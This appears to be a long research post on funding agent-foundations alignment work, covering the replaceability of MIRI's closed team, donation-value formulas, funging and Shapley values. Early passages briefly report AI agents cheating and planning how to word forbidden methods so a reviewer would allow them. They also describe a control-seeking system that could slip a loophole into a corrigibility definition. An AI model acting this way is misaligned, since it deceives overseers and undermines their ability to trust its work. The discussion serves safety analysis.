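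The argument depends on two assumptions, which the post describes as plausible. The first is that aligning AI on tasks people can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to make their products useful. The second is that models that only predict, rather than act as agents, could help with the harder tasks at little risk. If both are true, AI will make much present alignment research obsolete, whatever its subject. At least one reader replied that he already discounts alignment research for this reason.

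The consistency argument is right that a donor who turns down agent foundations because AI will do it later has to ask whether AI will also do the other research they might fund, such as a year of work on flattery by AI models. But the donor needn't discount all research equally, since AI will take over some kinds sooner than others. On the evidence of 2026, the discount should be largest for research on misbehaviour that tests can measure and for proving theorems that somebody has already stated. It should be smaller for finding definitions, which takes up much of the time in agent foundations.

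The second assumption already looks doubtful, because the companies use models that do more than predict. Chen and colleagues used agents, and their monitoring found that 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent, involved cheating. Some of those agents planned how to describe a forbidden method so that the reviewer would allow it. None of the attempts to cheat became a reported result, but the experimenters had objective tests and could read the agents' reasoning.

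The first reason for doing the theory now is that people may need it before they can trust AI to produce it. If people can't tell whether an AI system is aligned, they shouldn't rely on it to define alignment. Lean solves this problem for proofs, because it can check a proof even if a hostile system wrote it. But Lean can't check whether a definition captures the intended concept, so a system acting to keep control could propose a definition of corrigibility with a loophole and then prove true theorems about it.

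Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments, even if they aren't trying to sabotage it. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise, so mistakes could get through. Two of the paper's four authors, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, later helped found Resolution, which is still betting on automation.

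The second reason is that somebody must be able to judge the output, and people learn to recognise good work partly by doing it. Judging AI output is already difficult in mathematics. Alpöge's attempt to turn the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof into something people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, 2026). Experts can sometimes make such proofs understandable, as they had a month earlier with an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

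A number theorist can rely on a theorem without understanding why it is true. Relying on a result in this way would be much less useful in agent foundations, if MIRI was right that the aim is to become less confused. For example, a definition of trust won't help an engineer notice that the system she is building doesn't meet it if she doesn't understand the definition.

The post on consistency gives two further reasons for people to do some of the work themselves. Trying it shows them how hard the problem is, which helps them decide whether to press for such systems not to be deployed at all. Early human work also sets the direction for later work by AI systems, so a bad starting point could spoil everything built on it. The post notes that all these reasons apply to s-risk research as well.

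There is reason to keep some people in the field, but not necessarily many. A handful of experts could judge far more results than they could produce, as a journal editor does. If AI produces most of the results, the case for funding a human team depends increasingly on the team's judgement, and five people with good judgement may be enough.

### Somebody has to ask

AI systems would replace a closed team only if somebody decided to use them for this work. They can make up for a shortage of ability, but agent foundations seems to have been shorter of people interested in doing it. An AI company has no more commercial reason to spend $135,000 on a theorem about self-trust than it had to hire a logician.

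Still, the cost of the work affects who could do it. A single enthusiast could do little when it needed a team of specialists for several years. If it needs one person who knows what to ask and a modest computing budget, a graduate student or a small donor could continue a line of research. Resolution already has the interest, the money and the AI systems, and the people there who know which questions to ask about self-trust are mostly MIRI's former researchers.

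## How can the replaceability of a small research group be estimated?

If a research group closes, the world loses whatever the group would have found in time and nobody else will. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* points out that citations can't measure this loss, because they show how much later work used an idea but not how much later the idea would otherwise have been found. A simple model of that delay gives a rough estimate of the loss and shows which facts about a group matter most.

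### The chance of a result in time

Suppose alignment requires one particular result, such as a usable theory of when an agent can trust its successor, and the result is useful only if someone finds it within D years. People outside the group find it at a yearly rate h0, meaning that if nobody has found it yet, their chance of finding it in any short period is h0 multiplied by the length of the period in years. The group's work adds a yearly rate h1.

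To get the chance that nobody finds the result, divide the D years into n short steps. The chance of failure in one step is 1 − (h0 + h1)D/n, and the chance of failure in every step is that number raised to the power n. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−(h0 + h1)D), where exp(x) means eˣ. If the group stops and people make up a fraction r of its effort, h1 shrinks to r·h1. The closure therefore reduces the chance of success by

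exp(−(h0 + r·h1)D) − exp(−(h0 + h1)D).

This example uses h0 = 0.02, h1 = 0.03 and D = 10. The value of h0 is the low end of the annual rate Clancy used for an idea that one researcher drops, and the value of h1 is only for illustration. With the group, the chance of having the result in time is about 39 per cent. If the group stops and nobody replaces any of its work, the chance falls to 18 per cent, a loss of 21 percentage points. If others replace half of the work, the loss is about 10 points.

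| Years to the deadline | Chance of success with the group | Loss if r = 0 | Loss if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 22% | 12.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 39% | 21.2 points | 9.8 points |
| 30 | 78% | 32.6 points | 12.7 points |
| 100 | 99% | 12.9 points | 2.3 points |

With these rates and no replacement, closing the group does the most harm when the deadline is about 30 years away. If the deadline is much sooner, the group would probably have failed anyway, and if it is much later, somebody else will probably succeed.

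How much the outsiders matter also depends on the deadline. Doubling h0 to 0.04 cuts the loss only from 5.6 points to 5.4 when the deadline is two years away, but from 12.9 points to 1.7 when it is 100 years away. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can therefore make do with a rough estimate of background effort and concentrate on how good the group is and who would take over its work.

Others usually take time to begin replacing a group's work. Suppose they replace none of it for two years, then half of the group's effort after that. If the deadline is 30 years away, the two-year delay adds only about one point to the loss. If the deadline is three years away, the delay raises the loss from 4.0 points to 6.7, compared with 8.1 if nobody ever replaced the work.

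The formula assumes that half the effort finds results at half the rate. If the best ideas come first and each extra researcher adds less than the last, half the effort might still find results at 70 per cent of the rate, and the ten-year loss would be nearly 6 points instead of 10. For a very small team, the loss could be larger than 10 points if two people who can no longer argue with each other every day get much less than half as much done as four.

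It also assumes that one result is enough. If a safe system needs two separate results, each with the rates above, the chance of having both within ten years is 15 per cent with the group and 3 per cent without it. The closure then lowers the chance of success by fewer percentage points than when one result was enough, but it removes about four fifths of that chance instead of just over half.

The rates at which outsiders solve such problems are hard to estimate from history. Game theorists had left the grain-of-truth problem unsolved for 22 years when MIRI's researchers described reflective oracles. A wait that long would be unsurprising if outsiders had a 2 per cent yearly rate of solving it. But even at a rate of nearly 14 per cent a year, they would fail for 22 years about one time in 20, so this case rules out very little.

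### Adding up the replacement fraction

To estimate r, add up the former members who carry on, allowing for how much time they spend on the work and how productive they are, and then add the people who enter because of the exit:

r = (sum of t × p over the members who continue + E) / N.

Here N is the number of full-time researchers the group had. For each former member who continues, t is the time she spends on the group's problems, as a fraction of the time she would have spent on them in the group, and p is her productivity during that time relative to what it would have been in the group. E is the number of entrants, in full-time equivalents.

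Suppose a group of four closes, and three of its members continue at 60 per cent of their former time and 80 per cent of their former productivity. They supply 3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44 researchers' worth of work. If new entrants add another 0.5, then r = (1.44 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.49.

It can be hard to tell whose work stopped. In spring 2026, MIRI's *Team* page still listed Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under "Research". The page may have been out of date, or MIRI may have kept Eisenstat on when the others left. If it did, his work never stopped, and he belongs neither in N nor among the people who continued. He has gone on producing theory. *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (Eisenstat, 2026), a talk given in September 2026, presented a proof that under certain conditions any two models of the hidden variables behind the same observations must roughly correspond.

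It is easier to ask researchers how they spend their time than to classify it. Demski reports in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* that he spent part of 2025 guiding four mentees, and later wrote up some ideas about machine learning, for which he has found someone interested in running experiments. The mentoring takes time from his own research but may add researchers later. Whether the machine-learning ideas count depends on how broadly agent foundations is defined.

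Productivity, p, has to be compared with what the same person would have achieved in the group in the same year. AFFINE quotes Demski as saying in 2026 that, with Claude 4.8, he feels he can "just keep going and keep making progress". Even if he now gets far more done in a month than he did in 2023, p could still be below 1, because he would have had Claude at MIRI too.

Entrants should count only if they came because of the exit, which is usually impossible to tell. AFFINE's seminars are a rare case where the connection is visible, because the founders first tried to use AFFINE to fund MIRI's former researchers. If one of the thirty participants in 2026 becomes a full-time researcher, it would be fair to credit at least part of that to the closure. But the people MIRI would have trained if it had kept the team have to be subtracted, so E can be negative.

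### What the replacements would have done instead

People who enter the field give up other work, and a donor who cares about the world as a whole should subtract the value of that work. *Replaceability with differing priorities* describes how the effects can spread when someone takes a job. The person who would otherwise have had it goes elsewhere and may displace a third person, who displaces a fourth. The chain ends when somebody takes a post that would have stayed empty or leaves the field, and the total effect is the sum of the differences each move makes.

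Nobody can trace all of that for a real closure. A rough correction is to multiply E by 1 − w, where w is the value of a year of the entrants' old work divided by the value of a year of work on the group's problems. If w is 0.4 in the example above, the half-time entrant counts as 0.3 and r falls from 0.49 to 0.44. If the old work was equally valuable, w is 1, the entrant adds nothing, and r is 0.36.

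People who leave the field also do useful work, though how useful depends on the donor's views. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes himself on the crowdfunding site Manifund as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement", and runs a project on such enhancement in Berkeley. It isn't clear whether he was still on the team when it closed. Donors who agree with Soares and Yudkowsky that cleverer people should solve alignment would see such a move as a gain, but those who think the theory is urgent would see a loss.

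*Replaceability with differing priorities* suggests that if only a tenth of a community shares your priorities, the work done by people far down a chain of displacement may be worth about a tenth as much to you as it is to them. A commenter replied that this is too pessimistic about the first person displaced, because anyone who wanted the original job probably has a second choice that you would also like.

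### Asking people

The easiest way to get these numbers is to ask the people who know the work best, but they have a stake in the answer. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee said that MIRI's experiments lean "toward the sorts of things that no one else is trying". He may well be right, but any organisation that wants donations gains by seeming irreplaceable. An organisation that closes a team has the opposite incentive, because the closure seems less damaging if the researchers are expected to continue their work.

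Honest people can also be bad at judging what would have happened otherwise. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared what participants in an American job-training programme thought it had done for them with the effects estimated from an experiment. They found no relationship between the two. Participants' opinions were related to how much help they had received and how their situation had changed since before the programme. A researcher whose team has closed could easily make the same mistake. If her next year goes better than her last, she may decide that the closure did no harm, although the year might have gone better still with the team.

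She can probably report more reliably how many days a week she spent on self-trust. Rival groups can also say which of the problems they would take up, who would do the work, and what that person would drop. They understand the research better than most donors do, but they compete for the same money and may exaggerate what they could take on. If a rival can't name anyone who would do the work, its assurance that the work would continue is worth little. What the person would drop also helps to estimate w.

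Funders see the applications they turn down, which gives them information nobody else has. Their predictions of what they would fund are less useful, because they can change their minds. Open Philanthropy, for example, went from doubting MIRI's programme to paying for the team's revival. A funder may also play down its willingness to step in, hoping another donor will pay first. So it is better to ask funders which researchers applied after a closure and how much each received than to ask what they would do next time.

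### Counting papers and people

Counts of papers are harder to slant than opinions, but they depend on how each paper is dated and attributed. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), which presents a theory of cause and effect, was published six months after the closure, but four of its six authors gave MIRI as an affiliation. Counting by date would therefore place the paper after the closure, even though counting by affiliation would credit it to MIRI.

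Small counts are also noisy. Gillen's list has four items from the two years on either side of the closure, and three of them came afterwards. If the closure had made no difference and each item was equally likely to fall on either side, at least three of the four would come afterwards 31 per cent of the time.

Comparing a subject with similar ones is a better method. Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, use publication data in this way to estimate what would have happened without a technical topic such as deep learning. Applying the method to MIRI's closure of its agent-foundations team would require a branch of alignment theory that the closure didn't affect. Natural abstractions is a poor choice because it includes some of the old team's work. Shallow Review's *Theory* page credits it with ten papers in 2025, the same number as agent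 foundations, but the outputs on its *Natural abstractions* page include Eisenstat's *Condensation*, Demski's review of it, and *Factored space models*.

Base rates from other sciences avoid the problem of small numbers, but they come mostly from crowded fields. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that structural biology teams beaten to a discovery are only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. Most duplicates therefore appear in print, but a rate based on such a crowded field will probably make work in a field of 25 people look more replaceable than it is.

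### Forecasts made before the event

A forecast made before a group closes at least can't be adjusted to fit the outcome. In June 2024, a supporter of the team wrote in the discussion of MIRI's newsletter (2024) that a plan for fiscal sponsorship would "probably work for most of the individuals". Two months later, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that he mainly expected to continue with agent foundations, although he had no grant. The sponsorship plan raised little money, but Demski did continue, as he had expected.

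Neither forecast gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score them properly. A more useful forecast would be "there is an 80 per cent chance that at least three members will spend half their time on these problems in June 2026". The usual penalty is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If this event happened, a forecaster who gave it 80 per cent would get a penalty of 0.04, and one who gave it 40 per cent would get 0.36. The MIRI employee who defended the organisation's record also said that its private estimates of whether projects would work seem "pretty calibrated", but gave no figures.

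Estimating r requires two forecasts, one of what a group's members would do if it closed and one of what they would do if it stayed open. Only one of these futures happens, so if the group closes, we can check the first forecast but never the second. A forecast can also change the outcome, since a confident prediction that nobody will rescue a team may persuade a donor to rescue it.

### A range for MIRI's team

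All four identifiable members of MIRI's last team continued the research or came back to it. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance would run from about 40 per cent to 100 per cent. Even this interval is too narrow, because the four weren't independent. They knew each other, faced the same shortage of grants, and ended up with the same employer. The count could also easily miss a colleague who quietly took a job elsewhere, since people who came back are easier to identify.

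The estimates below cover the two years after the closure, from July 2024 to June 2026, before the new team at Resolution.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time researchers on the team (N) | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Members who continued | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of their time (t) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity compared with staying (p) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Entrants because of the exit, less those lost (E) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
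| Replacement fraction (r) | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |

The team of ten comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, and the team of five allows for one unidentified member. The middle figure for time assumes the four worked at half speed for six months and at about 83 per cent afterwards. The productivity figures are guesses. The high figure for entrants counts each of the two extra people in the earlier headcount as a quarter of an experienced researcher. The low figure assumes the field lost an equal amount in people MIRI would have trained.

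The estimate reaches either end only if every guess is wrong in the same direction. The assumptions about team size and share of time matter most. Varying only those two gives 0.18 to 0.81, so a reasonable range for r is about 0.2 to 0.8, with a middle estimate a little over 0.5. This range is a judgement about uncertain inputs and has no exact probability. If Eisenstat never stopped working for MIRI, leaving him out only lowers the middle estimate from 0.54 to 0.51.

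MIRI could narrow the range with little effort by publishing the names of the team's members. With the other assumptions at their middle values, r is 0.27 for a team of ten and 0.68 for a team of four. Short accounts from former members of how they spent the two years would help almost as much.

With the illustrative rates from the start of this section and a ten-year deadline, r = 0.8 implies a loss of about 4 percentage points, the middle estimate about 9, and r = 0.2 about 16. These losses depend just as much on how good one thinks the team was. If its yearly rate was 0.01 instead of 0.03, the loss falls to between 1.5 and 6 points. MIRI's leaders had little hope of significant results in time, so they might have put the rate even lower.

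Those losses apply if the two years after the closure are typical of the whole decade. If the four researchers now do as much at Resolution as they would have done at MIRI, r for the remaining eight years is 4/5 under the middle assumption about the team's size. The ten-year average is then about 0.75, and the loss is about 5 points. A donor deciding in June 2024 could not have known that and would have had to use a figure closer to the one for the first two years.

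The range also shouldn't be applied directly to another small group, because in the middle estimate all of the replacement comes from MIRI's former members. If the other group's members would all take jobs at AI companies after it closed, any replacement would have to come from entrants. For a team of five, the table's figures for entrants give an r between −0.1 and 0.1.

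## How does replaceability change the value of funding one organisation?

A donor deciding whether to fund a research group needs to predict whether another donor would fund it if she didn't, and whether others would do the research if nobody funded the group. The answers can be very different. Nobody on Manifund gave Kosoy the money for a third researcher, but that is weak evidence about whether a university mathematician will one day prove the same theorems. MIRI's agent-foundations team, by contrast, closed even though MIRI still had just over two years of reserves at the end of 2024.

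Let f be the chance that another donor would fill the gap, and r the replacement fraction if nobody does. Let v be the value of the group's work per dollar, and a the value per dollar of whatever the other donor would otherwise fund. Then each dollar the donor gives is worth

(1 − f)(1 − r)v + f·a.

The first term covers the case where no other donor would have paid. The gift keeps the group going, but others would have done a fraction r of its work if it had stopped, so the gift adds only the rest. The second term covers the case where another donor would have paid. The group does the same work either way, and the gift frees the other donor's money for something else.

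Suppose v = 10, f = 0.4, r = 0.5 and a = 4. The gift is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 per dollar, less than half of what the donor would expect from looking at the group's work alone. As r rises from about 0.2 to 0.8, the range estimated for MIRI's team, the gift's value falls from 6.4 to 2.8. Whether another donor would have paid matters less in this example. With r = 0.5, the gift is worth 5 if nobody else would have paid and 4 if somebody certainly would have. If the other donor's next-best project were worth 6 instead of 4, the gift would do more good when somebody else was ready to pay than when nobody was.

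The formula leaves out what the replacements cost. After MIRI's team closed, grants and donations paid for Demski's research, and that money could have paid for something else. If replacements cost other donors 50 cents for each dollar of the group's budget, and that money would otherwise fund work worth 4 per dollar, keeping the group open saves a further 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, which raises the value of the gift to 5.8. The donor should then subtract the value of the useful work that some members would do in another field if the group closed.

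It also assumes that half the money buys half the work. A gift of $50,000 towards Kosoy's $200,000 third researcher might achieve nothing if no one else gave, or secure the whole post if others had already promised $150,000. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, give the example of a farmer with a boulder that takes two workers to lift. If she hires one, sees no result and concludes that workers are useless, she will never clear her field. Côté and Steuwer argue that charity evaluators make a similar mistake when they use the return on past donations to predict the return on the next one.

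### How GiveWell counts other people's money

Effective altruists use the term "funging", from "fungible", for cases where one donor's gift leads another to give less to the same recipient and spend the money elsewhere. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated the size of this effect for years. Its *The fungibility question* (2024) compares two places where a charity gives children medicine to prevent malaria. GiveWell put the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would otherwise fund the work at 20 per cent in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65 per cent in Togo. It valued one such funder's other spending at about 14 per cent as much as the medicine.

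On those figures, a grant keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 83 per cent, of its apparent value in Sokoto, but only 44 per cent in Togo. This is one reason GiveWell rated the programme in Sokoto about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and the one in Togo about 11 times. The calculation has no r, presumably because hardly anyone will hand out medicine that no funder has paid for. Research differs because people can keep working on a theorem without pay.

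A reader asked whether GiveWell's 20 per cent figure was arbitrary. A staff member replied that such figures are necessarily subjective guesses, and that GiveWell has occasionally checked how many of the programmes it turned down found money elsewhere.

A gift can also draw in money from others, which GiveWell calls leverage. In an example from GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018), a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without them, the government would have spent its money on something that saved 250. Dividing the combined $10,000 by 1,000 lives gives $10 per life. GiveWell now counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives the government would have saved anyway, which gives 750 lives at about $6.67 each.

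Donors should be suspicious when a charity promises high leverage. GiveWell (2011) pointed out that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that another funder is leveraging that donor. A foundation that is paying nine tenths of a project's costs may well have been willing to pay the last tenth.

Funging can happen even when a donor chooses the recipient herself. In an example from GiveWell (2021), a donor gives $50 to a vitamin charity that GiveWell was about to fund. GiveWell then gives that charity $50 less and puts the $50 towards malaria nets. Much the same happens to a small donor to any group with one large funder, if that funder reduces its grant when the group's other income rises.

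### Dividing the credit

When several people contribute to a project, their counterfactual values need not add up to the project's value. Suppose a team's work is worth 10, and either of two donors, Alice and Bob, would pay for all of it if the other didn't. Each then has a counterfactual value of zero. If the team instead needs both gifts, losing either donor would stop the work, so each has a counterfactual value of 10, and the total is 20.

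The Shapley value divides credit among contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could join. With two donors, each donor's credit is the average of what they add by joining first and what they add by joining second.

| Case | Alice adds if she joins first | Alice adds if she joins second | Her Shapley value | Her counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either donor is enough | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
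| The team needs both | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that donors should use the Shapley value to decide where to give, as well as to share out credit. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If each expects the other to join the shared project, joining looks better, because it makes a difference of 15 instead of 10. They then end up with a total of 15 when they could have had 20. The Shapley value of joining is 7.5 for each donor, so donors who used it would choose the separate projects.

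The usual objection is that other people's decisions are sometimes already settled. If Bob has paid his $1,000 and can't get it back, Alice can add 15 by completing the shared project or 10 by going elsewhere. If she follows a rule that has her go elsewhere because her share of the project is only 7.5, the world is worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point in 1984 with a case close to replaceability. Four people are enough to save 100 trapped miners, and five are available. You could join the rescue, or leave it to the other four and save ten people somewhere else. If you credit yourself with saving a quarter of the miners, you will join the rescue and the ten people elsewhere will die.

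Defenders of the Shapley value reply that these examples misuse it. If Bob's payment is fixed, only Alice has a decision to make, and for a single person the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. They add that large funders deal with each other year after year, which means few of their decisions are fixed. If a foundation always waits for others to pay first, they will learn to wait too.

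Even when every decision is open, though, neither measure is a reliable guide. Suppose three groups could each try to prove a theorem worth 8. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success. One attempt has an expected net value of 4 − 2 = 2. Two attempts also give 2, and three give 1. If each group assumes the other two will go ahead, it expects to add only 1 for a cost of 2, so all three drop out and nobody proves the theorem. After costs, the Shapley value of each attempt is 1/3, so groups that took part whenever it was above zero would all go ahead and waste some money. The groups would do best by agreeing that one of them will sit out.

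Shapley values are also hard to calculate, because a donor has to know what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved. Ten contributors make 1,024 combinations, and it is already hard to estimate what would have happened without one of them. Côté and Steuwer accept the method in principle but think aid donors never have enough information to use it. Donors to agent foundations have even less. A donor deciding on a grant does better to ask the few other funders what they plan to do, then estimate what her own gift would change. The Shapley value is more useful afterwards, when several funders want to share the credit without counting it twice.

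### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

The largest known funder of MIRI's research in its later years was Open Philanthropy, which made four main grants.

| Date | Amount | Period | How it decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Some support despite strong reservations about the research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very favourable review of logical induction |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500, including a later addition | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
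| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

Together they total about $14.6 million. All four supported MIRI as a whole, so they don't show how much money went to agent foundations, particularly after MIRI turned to other work in 2017.

The first grant is the most informative because Open Philanthropy explained it at length. Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the research, in addition to the reviews of the papers. His later summary of those reviews was more favourable than the grant write-up, which described the work as nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. The advisers compared the output they had seen with what a bright graduate student might do in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not the work was good.

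Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Several of its reasons for giving $500,000 fit the formula. It thought traditional funders were less likely to support MIRI than most other research it might fund, so f was low. It also expected MIRI to bring new people into the field without taking many from places where they would do more good, so little other work would be lost. Its doubts were mainly about v. Some other reasons, such as recognising MIRI's early work on the alignment problem and compensating its staff for time spent on the review, were unrelated to the next dollar's effect on research.

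A year later, a machine-learning researcher very highly regarded by Open Philanthropy's advisers praised logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), most of the advisers' arguments still left the funder sceptical, but it now had a stronger case that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy decided to aim at providing about half of MIRI's annual budget.

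How much other donors' gifts added to MIRI's funding depended on how strictly Open Philanthropy kept to that share. If it had matched whatever others gave, each outside dollar would have brought in another, but if it had topped MIRI up to a fixed budget, each outside dollar would have replaced one of its own. MIRI (2016) had already told supporters that its growth plans assumed they would keep giving, so it would have had to grow more slowly if they had stopped because of the first grant.

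The next two grants, in 2019 and 2020, are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) lists summer fellowships, workshops and internships among the planned activities, the kind of training newcomers lost when the team closed. But Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, and for both grants it left the amount to a committee of staff and outside advisers. Each member divided a set budget between several organisations, and each grant was the average of the members' allocations. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the funder was highly uncertain about the right amounts, and some individual donors thought it had investigated these organisations more deeply than it had. A donor who gave to MIRI because Open Philanthropy did was therefore relying on less evidence than she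 might have thought.

The 2020 grant and what remained of the previous one covered about 60 per cent of MIRI's expected budget for two years. The 2020 grant includes an unusually clear case of funging. MIRI (2020) first announced that $1.46 million of this grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then called off the partnership, and other funders supplied the money, so MIRI received the same amount. For Delo's contribution, f was therefore 1. If he had paid, the effect would have been on what those other funders did with their $1.46 million.

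### Who would fill a gap now?

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants, and not to expand into new ones for now. The announcement didn't name the areas, but one critic's list included unusual kinds of game theory, such as cooperation between agents that can't communicate, which is close to some of MIRI's decision theory. Moskovitz explained that grants took attention and worry as well as money, and that he wanted to devote these to work he believed in.

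A rich funder may therefore leave a gap unfilled even when the grant would cost it almost nothing. Open Philanthropy's staff agreed, and expected the opportunities it left unfunded to look better to other donors. Good Ventures has since become willing to consider some of the excluded areas again, so an estimate of f can go out of date within a year or two.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects both Good Ventures and other funders to give more in the coming years. Its $160 million grant to Resolution is about 11 times the total of its four main grants to MIRI. For a small donor who wants to help Resolution's agent-foundations team, f is probably close to 1. With f = 0.95 and the other numbers from the first example, her gift is worth about 4.05 per dollar, nearly all of it from what Coefficient Giving funds with the money she saves it. Smaller groups are less likely to have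 a large funder ready to replace her gift, though the British government supports some of them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supports Kosoy's laboratory and has supported MIRI. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and the fund promised to match the first $1.6 million. Late in the campaign, supporters counted only about $273,000 in donations and worried that MIRI would lose most of the match. Donors eventually gave just over $1.8 million.

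Donations exceeded the matching limit by about $200,000, so any one donor who gave less than that could have given nothing without reducing the matching money MIRI received. But nobody could know this while the campaign was struggling, and a gift then had a real chance of bringing in extra matching money. The fund could have spent any unclaimed matching money on other projects, so a careful donor would also have subtracted the value of those projects from the value of the match.

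MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that large new gifts followed the December shortfall. Someone who looked only at the shortfall would have underestimated how much other donors would give by June. None of this money revived the agent-foundations team, though MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research.

### An organisation, a person or a second group

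MIRI's change of direction shows the main risk of giving to an organisation, which is that its leaders can move general funds to other work. Earmarking a gift may not prevent this, because they can move the organisation's other money out of the project the donor has paid for. But an organisation can train people and give newcomers steady jobs. In one of Sempere's examples, three equally good applicants with nothing else to do apply for a post that would produce work worth 100. The organisation's Shapley value is 75, and each applicant's is about 8.3. When there are more good applicants than jobs, as Dovetail found with its fellowships, creating another job matters more than finding another applicant.

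The most experienced researchers are scarcer than the posts they could fill, and a donor can pay them directly. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists 13 grants totalling $488,350, averaging about $38,000, in the same month as MIRI's $7.7 million grant. One person received $7,700 to develop a project on inferring people's mental models from their behaviour. Large funders may neglect grants like this because a small application can take nearly as much staff time as a big one. A small donor who knows the researcher may be better able to judge the application. A new fund with full-time staff is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing.

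A donor who pays a person has to ask how much of the work that person would have done anyway. Suppose a donor had offered each of MIRI's four identifiable researchers $10,000 a month from July 2024, the sum one of Demski's readers suggested for a full-time researcher. This would have cost $480,000 a year, slightly less than Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI. Over two years, the donor would have spent $960,000 on eight researcher-years. But on the middle assumptions about their time, the four did about six researcher-years without this money, so it would have added about two, at about $480,000 each. It would also have freed some of the money that other donors gave them.

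She could have done better by paying for only the first six months. On the same assumptions, the researchers were working at half speed during those months, so $240,000 would have gained one researcher-year, while the other $720,000, for the following 18 months, would have gained only one more. This makes a bridging grant look about three times as good as continued support. The comparison depends on the researchers finding other money later, which nobody could have promised them in July 2024. A six-month offer might also have been too short to keep someone who had a job offer from an AI company.

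Starting a second group protects the field against another closure like MIRI's. Suppose a donor can pay for four researchers, and any group has a 25 per cent chance of closing before it finds anything important. If four researchers have a 20 per cent chance of finding an important result and two have a 14 per cent chance, a single group of four has a 0.75 × 20, or 15, per cent chance overall. With two separate pairs, there is about a 56 per cent chance that both survive and a 38 per cent chance that only one does, which raises the overall chance of the result to about 16.5 per cent.

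That small advantage is easy to lose. If two pairs who rarely talk have only a 17 per cent chance between them, instead of 20, the total falls to just under 15 per cent. If both groups depend on the same funder, they may close at the same time, so the second group gives little protection. The second group also needs a leader, who in a field this small would probably come from the first. A second group is worth most when it has a different funder and can recruit people the first would not have hired. In agent foundations, a good applicant whom one group turns down may have nowhere else to go unless somebody starts another group.

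### Neglected because it is worth little

Work that nobody else will fund or do may still be a poor use of a donation. If f and r are both zero, the formula gives v, and v may be small. For example, a gift to a team studying a question that interests only its members might be worth 2 per dollar. The gift in the first example was worth 4.6, even though others might have funded the work and would have replaced half of it. A donor also has to compare the result with the best other use of her money. If she could get 5 per dollar elsewhere, with f = 0.4, r = 0.5 and a = 4, she should fund the group only if v is above about 11.3.

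Neglect can be evidence that v is low. Suppose a donor thinks a programme is equally likely to be worth 10 per dollar or nothing, and that informed funders turn down 60 per cent of valuable programmes, because they run out of money or time, and 95 per cent of worthless ones. After one refusal, the chance that this programme is valuable falls from 50 to 39 per cent. After three independent refusals, it is 20 per cent, and the expected value of v has fallen from 5 to 2. If the second and third funders only copied the first, the chance stays at 39 per cent. A refusal is also very weak evidence if the funder didn't read the application.

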